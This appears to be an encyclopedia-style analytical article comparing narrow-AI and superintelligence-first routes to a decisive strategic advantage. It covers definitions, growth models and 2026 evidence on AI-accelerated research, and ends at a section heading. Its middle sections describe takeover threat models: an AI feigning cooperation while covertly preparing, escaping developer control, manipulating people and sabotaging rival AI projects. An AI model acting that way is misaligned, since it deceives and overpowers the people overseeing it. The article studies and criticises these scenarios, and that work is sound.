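# Decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI, compared with superintelligence-first scenarios

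## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. The holder could be a state, a company, an alliance, or an artificial intelligence acting on its own. The term comes from the study of advanced AI, where some people worry, and others hope, that whoever gets far enough ahead in the technology could end ordinary competition between powers. Most writers expect the lead to come from a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at nearly everything. A smaller group focuses instead on a government equipped with narrow AI, software that is very good at a few things and useless at the rest. *Narrow AI Nanny* (Alexey Turchin, 2018) is the fullest statement of this second idea.

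The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale traces the idea back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, until human intelligence fell far behind. Pimpale also finds a military precedent in the early Cold War, when the United States briefly had atomic weapons and its rivals did not. The idea has since entered policy debate. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) sort expert opinion into three camps, one of which, the "dominance doctrine", holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a DSA over all others.

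### The parts of the definition

Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

Whether an actor has a DSA depends on who its rivals are and when it is competing with them. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The comparison is with all rivals together, which sets a very high bar for a small group. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that the team need not outproduce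 the world, since control of the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The reader is right about the definition, since a DSA requires domination and output is only a rough proxy for it, but Christiano's numbers still give a sense of how large a productivity gain a small leader would need.

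Because the definition includes the words "and other", a DSA need not come from technology alone. The definition also doesn't require the holder to understand where its advantage comes from. Members of the same reading group argued over whether Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had held a DSA on a regional scale, since each brought down an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Sceptics attributed the victories to imported disease, the seizure of enemy leaders and large numbers of local allies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI trying to take power would have human allies too.

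One actor must hold the power, though. Grace points out that the copies of an AI program could together be worth more than the combined efforts of the rest of humanity without giving anyone a DSA, because different people would control different copies. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way.

An actor can have a DSA and let it lapse without using it. It can also have one without knowing it. Turchin notes that a state may not realise how far ahead it is if its rivals are deliberately vague about their own strength.

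Finally, domination requires more than the ability to cause destruction. Several states could already wreck much of civilisation with their weapons, but none of them dominates the world, because the others could retaliate. The EA Forum entry suggests that a dominant actor might have to be invulnerable to future attacks as well as existing ones. This condition is hard to meet, so showing that an AI could do terrible damage does not show that it could give anyone a DSA.

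### From a DSA to a singleton

An actor that fully used a DSA would create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its territory, including taxation and the division of land. The concept is much wider than world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that worked almost unnoticed in the background would qualify, as would a moral code that enough people followed and enforced. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thinks all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no participant can safely leave.

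In theory, a DSA leads to a singleton in a few steps. The leader uses its superior technology to keep everyone else from catching up, especially in the fields its own security depends on, and eventually no other independent power remains at the top level.

Yet Bostrom lists several reasons for human leaders to stop before the end of that path. The more resources a state has, the less it values extra ones, so a government will not stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. People follow rules that forbid some acts whatever the payoff. Revolutionaries often win and then fail to get what they fought for, which makes others wary of irreversible steps. Conquest consumes lives and resources, and conquest by nuclear war would have done so on a monstrous scale even against an enemy with no bomb. The winning group could also turn on itself. If sixty members of a hundred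 can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and a still smaller clique can turn on the thirty-five. Each of the original hundred therefore has some reason to keep the old rules.

A singleton can also form without a DSA. The world's powers might converge on the same values, or a war might frighten them into agreeing to a common authority. An actor can also have a DSA without ever using it to form a singleton.

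### A lower bar and a more practical test

Bostrom's definition may be too strict for someone mainly concerned with catastrophe. An AI could kill hundreds of millions of people in a failed bid for power without ever having had a DSA. Kaj Sotala (2018) therefore introduced the term "major strategic advantage" in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of his own longer chapter. He defines it as a set of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophic risk is one that could seriously damage human well-being across the world and cause ten million or more deaths.

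Turchin uses the term differently, which can mislead. He takes a major strategic advantage to be the kind that AI can provide before superintelligence arrives, and a DSA to be the overwhelming kind that requires superintelligence. By that definition narrow AI could never yield a DSA, which cannot be what he intends, since his paper's main claim is that it may. He does concede that most of the narrow-AI methods he describes would give only a major strategic advantage. Sotala distinguished the two by what the holder can do, whatever sort of AI it has, and one of his scenarios gives a DSA to a company whose AI has only the particular abilities that a takeover needs. His definition leaves open whether narrow AI could yield a DSA.

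Pimpale finds Bostrom's singleton too vague to help anyone judge whether a given weapon or policy would be decisive. He proposes an operational test instead. An actor has a DSA if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop every other actor from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues its own development. He reasons that such an actor would eventually dominate without having to conquer anyone, because it would keep advancing while its rivals could not.

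The test replaces Bostrom's criterion of world domination with something an analyst could check, which is whether rivals' programmes would stop. It also includes the will to act, which Bostrom had kept out of the definition. Pimpale argues that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage. His example is an engineered disease that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. A terrorist group might find that acceptable and a democracy would not, so the disease could be a DSA for the terrorist group but not for the democracy.

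That argument is reasonable for weapons nobody would use, but less convincing for other capabilities, because political will can change with an election, a coup or a crisis while the capability remains. Military planners facing a rival's new system would be foolish to assume that the rival's current scruples will last. Bostrom's definition is useful for judging what others have reason to fear, and Pimpale's for judging what is likely to happen.

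### Three cases

The three standards give different verdicts on the same facts.

| Case | DSA in Bostrom's sense | Major strategic advantage | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doomsday weapon that also kills its owner | No | Yes | No |
| A large but temporary military lead | Only if the holder could finish the job before the lead closes | Usually | Only if the holder could and would stop its rivals for good |
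| An enforceable treaty that gives one coalition control of AI | Probably, for the coalition | Not by itself | Yes, for the coalition |

A doomsday weapon is the clearest example of a capability that passes the ten-million mark without giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Using it would leave nobody to dominate the world or continue developing technology. Threatening to use it might make the world obey briefly, but the owner would have to persuade every government that it was ready to die over each act of disobedience. A demand to stop all work on better technology would invite many such acts, most of them small and some of them secret.

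Whether a temporary lead counts as a DSA depends largely on what the holder can do before it ends. Bostrom's definition sets no minimum duration, so a state that could dominate the world this year has a DSA this year, even if it hesitates and loses the chance by the next. Pimpale's standard is harder to meet because a two-year lead counts only if two years are enough to shut down rivals' programmes permanently. Temporary leads matter for the narrow-AI idea because Turchin expects any DSA won that way to be temporary, lasting perhaps no more than a year.

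Any number of actors can reach Sotala's threshold, a major strategic advantage, at the same time, even if some are well behind in the technological race. He observes that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. By contrast, two actors can both hold a DSA only in the odd and very dangerous situation where whichever strikes first will win.

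The treaty is Pimpale's own example. He imagines a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that many European countries run jointly, with strong punishments for countries that defect. The agreement would be backed by force, but no one would have to use it for the joint leadership of the participating countries to hold a DSA. The word "unilateral" fits only if the coalition counts as one actor, and it's not obvious that it does if members can leave. Whether the treaty meets Bostrom's definition depends on how much other power comes with control of AI. If advanced AI determines military and economic strength, the coalition could dictate to everyone and would be close to founding a singleton, but if AI is one important industry among others, the coalition would only have a valuable monopoly. The treaty itself kills no one, so it is not a major strategic advantage, though the systems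 the coalition builds under it might well be.

### Narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence and takeoff

Narrow AI is highly capable in one or a few domains but lacks general problem-solving ability. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, plays all three better than any human and can do nothing else. AI that has general problem-solving ability is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Amadori and colleagues report that the term is commonly used for systems that could automate most of the tasks people perform. Large language models don't fit neatly into either category, since a single model can write software, translate and answer medical questions.

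Superintelligence is more advanced still. Bostrom defines it as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Amadori and colleagues report a wider range of uses, from AI that surpasses the brightest individuals in every field to AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The second threshold is much higher, since a machine can be a better physicist than anyone alive without being better than all physicists put together. A machine attempting world domination would be up against something closer to humanity's combined intelligence.

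Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its speed affects whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a fast takeoff, which takes days or weeks, the leading project could finish the transition before the runner-up starts it. If takeoff is slow and lasts years, several projects may go through it at the same time, without any of them gaining a large lead.

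Writers use labels such as "slow" and "soft" takeoff inconsistently. Bostrom uses "slow" for a takeoff that lasts many years or decades, while Pimpale uses it for one that lasts months to years, and he thinks language models are unlikely to allow a faster one. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a "soft" takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. If the Industrial Revolution took about eighty years, a soft takeoff would take between about ten months and eight years.

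### Three meanings of "narrow"

"Narrow" is the most ambiguous word in the subject, because writers use it for at least three separate limits on a machine. The system may work in only a few domains. It may lack agency, meaning that it pursues no goals of its own and acts only as a person's instrument. Or it may be unable to improve itself, so that it never starts the chain of ever better designs that Good described. A system can have one of these limits without the others, although people often picture them all together, as in a chess program or a spam filter.

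A system can act autonomously even if it works in only a few domains. Turchin cites press reports of MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme that works in a single domain. It is meant to neutralise foreign cyberattacks instantly, with no human involved between detection and response, and could also be used to launch retaliatory strikes.

A system can lack agency and still handle every subject. One example would be an "oracle" that answers any question put to it but does nothing else. Lacking agency may also limit a system less than it seems to. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it, and the AI effectively runs the company without taking any action itself.

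A system can be general and have goals without improving itself. Turchin takes an example from the writer Alex Mennen, who imagined an AI that could build a more capable successor but chose not to because it had not worked out how to make the successor share its goals. Human developers face the same problem when they build an AI.

Turchin defines narrow AI as AI limited in its domains, whose power comes from large amounts of data and other resources rather than from its "wit". But part of the support he cites concerns the limit on self-improvement. Mennen and others had argued that an AI might gain a DSA without an intelligence explosion, but their arguments allow the AI to be fully general, so they do not show that generality is unnecessary. Turchin also stretches the word "narrow" when he lists ways in which narrow AI could raise the intelligence of groups. He includes prediction markets,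 collectively edited wikis and large "self-improving organizations" such as Google, where most of the general intelligence belongs to the staff. His narrow AI is often better understood as a set of specialised tools used by a very capable human institution.

### The two routes

In the superintelligence-first scenario, one general system becomes superintelligent before anyone holds a DSA, and its superintelligence then gives a DSA either to the people who control it or to the system itself. In the narrow-AI scenario, no such system exists yet. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, which Turchin thinks would most probably be the American National Security Agency or some part of the Chinese government, combines specialised tools for surveillance, code-breaking and data analysis until it can learn its rivals' secrets and track their actions while protecting its own secrets. The state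 uses that knowledge to disarm its rivals or make them give way, and then builds a worldwide surveillance system to stop unauthorised work on dangerous AI. Turchin calls this solution "dangerous but realistic" and proposes it as a way to prevent superintelligence.

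## How a single superintelligence is supposed to gain the advantage

The standard version of the superintelligence-first scenario comes from chapters 4 to 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They discuss how fast a machine might go from human-level ability to superintelligence, whether the first project to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and what the machine could do with its abilities. The opening steps go back to Good's earlier argument about machines that design better machines. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from 2001 onwards. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), he popularised, and may have coined, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for it. He also defended the idea against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of essays, to which colleagues contributed.

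### The argument in steps

Bostrom doesn't present his argument as a list of premises, so his readers have had to write the list for him. Katja Grace's attempt in *Superintelligence 6* has ten steps for chapter 4 alone, some of them assumptions that she had to supply. A shorter version that covers all three chapters goes like this:

1. Researchers build a machine with roughly human-level general ability.
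2. Its success attracts money and talent, so more effort goes into improving it, and improving it doesn't become much harder.
3. The machine reaches "crossover", the point at which it does most of the work of improving itself.
4. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. It becomes superintelligent before any rival project can follow.
5. It uses its skill at AI research to give itself whatever strategic abilities it still lacks.
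6. It, or whoever controls it, prepares in secret and then acts before rivals have anything comparable. At that point it has a DSA.

Bostrom thought going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he did not rule out decades. Grace was not persuaded. She thought the most controversial assumption was that fast progress before crossover would either be explosive itself or soon lead to crossover.

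Her example shows how hard crossover is to reach. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. Google's staff search the web too, so the company's next improvement should arrive a little sooner. But if they spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save only 0.05 per cent of their time, and the feedback is negligible. Google would reach something like crossover only if its products did nearly everything its employees needed, so that a 10 per cent improvement in the products made the employees almost 10 per cent more productive.

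Until crossover, most of the improvement in the leading project's system comes from the rest of the world. Katja Grace infers that the rest of the world must be improving at a similar rate during that period. If so, a project can break away only after crossover, or shortly before it.

### The growth relation

Bostrom models the speed of the process with one relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

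Optimisation power is the amount of quality-weighted design effort put into the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to make the system one unit more intelligent. The relation is true by definition, so how fast the system improves depends on how the two terms behave.

The simplest case has constant recalcitrance, R, and a system that has passed crossover and supplies its own optimisation power in proportion to its capability, C. If the effort is kC, where k is a constant, then

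dC/dt = kC / R

and the solution is exponential growth, C(t) = C(0) × e^(kt/R). A machine that is twice as capable does twice as much work on itself, and each unit of work buys the same gain, so capability rises by the same percentage every month. It doubles every D = 0.69 × R/k units of time, since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

If a rival follows the same curve as the leader but runs behind by a time L, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D), where D is the time capability takes to double. With an illustrative lead of four months, the factor is about 1.26 if capability doubles every year, 16 if it doubles every month, and over 100,000 if it doubles every week. A four-month lead that would hardly matter in an ordinary industry could therefore be overwhelming during a fast takeoff. The formula leaves out theft and sabotage, either of which could change L.

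Under steady exponential growth, the ratio between the leader's capability and a rival's stays constant. For that ratio to grow, the doubling time has to shrink. It does in a model Bostrom considered, where recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/C and C is capability. Capability then follows dC/dt = kC², where k is a constant. The solution is hyperbolic, so capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives the timetable for Bostrom's version, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

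If capability follows a simple hyperbolic curve, the leader is 1 + L/T times as capable as its rival, where L is the length of its lead and T is the time left before the date when its own curve reaches infinity. With a four-month lead, it would be twice as capable four months before that date, five times as capable one month before, and more than 120 times as capable one day before. Real capability can't become infinite, so the model has to break down at some point, but the leader might have a decisive advantage before then.

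These factors are hard to interpret because capability has no agreed unit. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots in the same time is twice as smart, or only smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. If one researcher measures a quantity and another measures its square root, the first will find a sixteenfold lead where the second finds a fourfold one, and both will be correct. The formula shows how much more a given lead matters when progress is fast, but not how much military power that lead provides.

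### From intelligence to power

An AI could be far more intelligent than everyone else and still be unable to dominate them. Bostrom explains how it could gain that ability through what he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's summary of his sixth chapter, lists these superpowers and their uses.

| Cognitive superpower | Use in a bid for control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
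| Strategising | Reaching distant goals against opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and talking its way out of human control |
| Hacking | Seizing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning the money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation, so a system with the hacking superpower would have to be better than all the world's intelligence services and security firms put together. A system wouldn't need every superpower at the start, because one that was good enough at AI research could build itself the social or strategic skills it lacked. This is why intelligence amplification matters more to the argument than the other five superpowers.

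Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that gradually contributes more to its own improvement. In the second, it becomes the main force behind that improvement, a point called crossover. This sets off an intelligence explosion, which lets it develop any superpowers it lacks. In the third phase, covert preparation, it works out a robust long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative, and escapes its developers' control if it has to. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the humans who might oppose it.

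The AI in this scenario has goals of its own. If a government or company kept control of the system, the first two phases could be the same, but the secrecy in the third would be directed at foreign powers or competitors. The controllers would also have to decide to carry out the fourth, and the reasons for restraint that Bostrom gives, such as the losses and expense of conquest and the danger of irreversible steps, would apply to them.

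In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the slight increase in brain size and complexity that separated humans from other apes and led to mastery of the planet. Davis replies that the much larger increases before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would compare to people as people compare to mice, but Davis asks whether it might instead compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse.

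Readers in Grace's group also pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power, because they had not yet accumulated the knowledge and tools that a modern child spends years learning to use. This weakens the comparison with apes, but it helps Davis less than it might seem to, because an AI trained on humanity's writings starts out with much of that knowledge. It would still lack practical experience and the institutions and equipment through which people turn knowledge into power.

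### The case against explosive growth

The philosopher Thorstad disputes an earlier step in the argument. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect a sustained period of accelerating growth to follow, leaving machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim, so he puts the burden of proof on its defenders.

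His main worry is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity also fell in computing, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years over that period only because the industry used ever more labour and capital.

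This seriously weakens the hyperbolic model. Bostrom supported the model by supposing that computing capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean recalcitrance had been falling as capacity grew, but effort was not constant. It is also unclear whether capacity measures intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

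Progress can accelerate even as recalcitrance rises. Suppose that, as capability C increases, recalcitrance grows as C^p and optimisation power as C^q. Capability then grows at a rate proportional to C^(q−p), and its percentage growth speeds up whenever q − p is greater than 1. If optimisation power is only proportional to capability, so that q is 1, percentage growth slows whenever recalcitrance rises with capability. But optimisation power could rise faster than capability, because a more capable system may attract more investment, which pays for more chips and more copies of the system to run on them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly says that progress can accelerate over time even when each improvement requires more work than the last, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results.

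Thorstad partly answers this. He says the difficulty of finding new ideas comes from the problem itself, so it remains when machines take over from human researchers, and even mildly diminishing returns add up over many rounds of self-improvement. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a short way beyond current knowledge. That concession matters because an actor could gain a DSA just by getting far enough ahead of its rivals, even if machines never became thousands of times smarter than people.

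The same applies to his argument about bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. That limit would rule out most visions of an explosion, but a tenfold speedup would still shorten a one-year doubling time to about five weeks. This would raise the advantage from a four-month lead from a factor of 1.26 to a factor of 10. That is far less than Christiano's 10,000-fold figure for a billion-dollar team, but it might be enough for a superpower that already had a large share of the world's money, soldiers and computers.

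Hanson disputes the claim that one project could leave everyone else behind. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he regards "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it, and innovations come from all over the economy. Large language models have made this less convincing than it was in 2014, since one model now does many kinds of mental work. But useful ideas still come from many laboratories, and a leader that depends on ideas from other laboratories will struggle to get far ahead of them.

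### Experiments and factories

Thinking faster doesn't make everything else go faster. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom *Superintelligence 6* cites among Bostrom's critics, expects that slower processes would soon limit what faster thinking could achieve. Thorstad's examples of such processes include mining materials, building chip factories and generating large amounts of electricity. It is hard to believe that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and any that didn't would delay the rest.

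AI research depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A superintelligence would still have to test many of its ideas on scarce chips. Some of the best algorithms may also pay off only at a very large scale, in which case they would be of little use until somebody built more data centres. Local opposition can slow that construction, and it helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

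Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept much of this by separating the stages. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat a technology explosion and an industrial explosion as distinct from the growth in AI capability itself. On that view, software might improve very quickly on existing chips, with laboratories and factories catching up later. Even the software stage is uncertain because it requires computing power for experiments, but nobody has shown that this requirement is fixed. Better researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer of them.

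Industrial delays would hinder some of the superpowers Bostrom describes more than others. Technology research and economic productivity rely heavily on physical equipment, while hacking, strategy and persuasion mostly use computers, institutions and people that already exist. Such delays are therefore a good objection to scenarios where an AI wins by inventing and mass-producing new weapons, but a weaker one to scenarios where it takes over what people have already built.

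### How much AI is speeding up AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial amount of AI research, so part of this debate had become empirical. Much of the argument about the results comes from people using "recursive self-improvement" to mean either any feedback from AI to its own development or only development without humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through a whole research organisation, with AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, and needn't consist of one program rewriting its own code. It is much easier to show that AI helps such an organisation than to show that the help leads to a sustained chain of improvements.

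AI clearly helps its developers more than it used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that from 2023 the company's staff used chatbots for short snippets of code, which they copied across by hand, and that by 2025 and 2026 agents were writing and editing entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more findings from the same document. The average Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

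OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart discussed in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from near zero in February to roughly $600 by late August. Simon Willison, a programmer, guesses that the steep rise after late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive, and lines of code are an even worse measure of that.

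AI models have been less impressive in tests of unaided research. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements, nearly all from a human community, had made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated the human effort at about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain. METR then gave six AI models the optimised code and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. Code that people have spent a long time optimising is hard to improve further, but recursive self-improvement would constantly face that problem.

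Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to orchard robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison holds, each new model may produce a burst of easy gains and then stall until a better model or a person can make the harder ones.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the whole loop would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if the number of human researchers and the supply of training chips stayed fixed. The condition has the same form as the one for q − p above. When AI improves by 1 per cent, the rate at which researchers find further improvements must rise by more than 1 per cent, after allowing for the growing difficulty of the work. If it rises by less, the acceleration fades.

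To estimate this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so they assume that the two rise in proportion. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15 per cent per point.

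The paper bases the actual figure on a 2026 estimate by Anthropic's staff that Claude made them four times as productive. Coding agents had brought little or no clear benefit in February 2025, and Anthropic's best model in the calculation scores 16 points higher than the one it had then. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. The paper considers the fourfold estimate very likely too high, so the true figure may be lower still.

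This comparison depends on uncertain estimates. One cited estimate has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, so a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But if staff were only twice as productive, the gain per point would be about 4 per cent and the loop would fail under either assumption. The calculation also averages over a period in which the returns were probably rising, and it relies on a staff survey from before OpenAI's spending jumped in August.

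The evidence suggests that AI was speeding up AI research by 2026, but nobody had shown that the process could sustain itself. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers wrote that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 were more doubtful. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the pace of growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

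Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not produce the all-round superintelligence in Bostrom's story. Cunningham and colleagues think progress would probably come first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software, mathematics and improving algorithms. The acceleration needs only the skills that speed up AI research, and those could improve quickly while a system's judgement in messier fields improved slowly. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small difference in technical skill between companies or states could still turn into a large difference in power. But the leader's system might be far better than anyone at finding flaws in code and no better than an experienced diplomat at predicting how a frightened government would react.

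## Why an AI might not need to be general

An AI that was brilliant at breaking into computers and mediocre at diplomacy would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Several writers think such a lopsided system could still give someone a DSA, and that it might arrive before any superintelligence. Sotala and Mennen have in mind an autonomous AI with uneven abilities, while Turchin and the engineer Eric Drexler are thinking of people who use AI as a tool, which is closer to the narrow-AI scenario.

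### Crucial capabilities

Sotala argues that an AI could take over the world if it had the specific abilities a takeover requires, even if it were bad at poetry and physics. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities, and his examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He starts from the usual argument that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. The second claim seems plausible because people imagine a superintelligence as having whatever abilities a takeover requires, which implies that only those abilities matter.

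A machine would only have to lead on the dimensions of intelligence that a takeover depends on. So people can't dismiss the worry about a takeover just by arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and no machine will lead on all of them.

The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't settle how many capabilities are crucial. If a takeover requires little besides hacking, a fairly limited system might manage it. If it also requires long-range planning, good judgement of people and the ability to recover from surprises, a system with all the crucial capabilities would be nearly a superintelligence. Sotala admits that he has no complete list of them. He also chose his three examples because they could do major damage, so they are better candidates for a major strategic advantage than for a decisive one.

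He sketches one scenario in which crucial capabilities lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Google starts to follow an AI's strategic advice and takes increasingly questionable steps to gain power, until society can no longer stop it. Meanwhile, the AI writes code that few people can understand, which detects other organisations' AI projects and subtly sabotages them. The AI needs very few abilities because Google already has the money, staff and legal standing. A government has even more of what a takeover requires, including an army.

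*Not all capabilities will be created equal* similarly argues that the usual milestones, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", are poor markers of the point at which humanity would lose control, because these terms deliberately leave open which capabilities matter. But both this essay and Sotala's argument are about AI agents. Applying them to narrow AI requires the further assumption that people can supply the abilities the machine lacks.

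### Attack and defence

In a 2016 essay, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala proposed that an AI would have to be good enough at some offensive capability to overcome humanity's defences. The same level of skill could therefore be decisive in one decade and nearly harmless in another, depending on how good vaccines or security software had become.

His example is an AI that can create plagues faster than people can contain them and is moderately good at logistics and production, but doesn't need to be better than people at everything. It releases the plagues, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over the buildings people have abandoned.

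Sotala thinks a small edge might be enough where attack is easier than defence. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks and each attack is independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

However, a single successful attack rarely lets the attacker dominate. Schneier adds that society mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system. Disarming a nuclear rival is even harder, since the attacker must deal with nearly every weapon and the defender needs only a few to survive.

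An attacker's methods also depend on which consequences it can accept. An AI that depends on power stations run by people can't safely kill those people unless it can replace them. Governments generally avoid engineered pandemics because the disease could spread to their own populations, but an AI with no body might not be deterred by that risk. Sotala concludes that an AI's values partly determine how intelligent it has to be, because a system that wants to avoid killing people will need more sophisticated methods. The same must be true of governments, since a state that hopes to lead a functioning world with its own cities intact can't use most of the crude methods that would suit an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi.

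### Which comes first

An AI starts an intelligence explosion when it becomes sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, and it gains a decisive strategic advantage when it becomes sufficiently better than humanity at getting its way in the world. Alex Mennen's *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that which comes first depends on the skills AI acquires early, though most writers assume it would be the explosion. An AI might spot a vulnerability that no human would think of, or it might become good enough at another form of engineering to build machines that outcompete people, but it would still have to get the materials for those machines.

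Mennen's evidence was that AI couldn't yet program AI well, and he thought this might turn out to be one of the tasks that are much harder for machines than for people. That is now the weakest part of his case. By 2026 agents were writing much of the code at the companies that build them, so skill at AI development seems to have come fairly early. A DSA could still come before an intelligence explosion, because those agents contributed little when METR asked them to improve heavily optimised code. Programming skill also helps with hacking, so the same improvements could bring both thresholds closer.

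In Mennen's other route to a decisive strategic advantage without an intelligence explosion, the AI declines to build a successor whose goals it can't control. He thinks an AI is more likely to hold back in this way if it resembles humans and has no explicit description of its goals.

Mennen accepts that an advantage gained without an intelligence explosion would be weaker. The AI would exceed human abilities by a smaller margin, so its attempt would be more likely to fail and people would have a better chance of containing it. It would also probably gain its advantage slowly. A reader pointed out that, without an explosion, companies would probably make many AIs of roughly human level and sell them worldwide. Mennen agreed that this was an important oversight. Several AIs might each gain a decisive advantage over humans but not over one another, so none would have a DSA in Bostrom's sense.

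### Capable tools in capable hands

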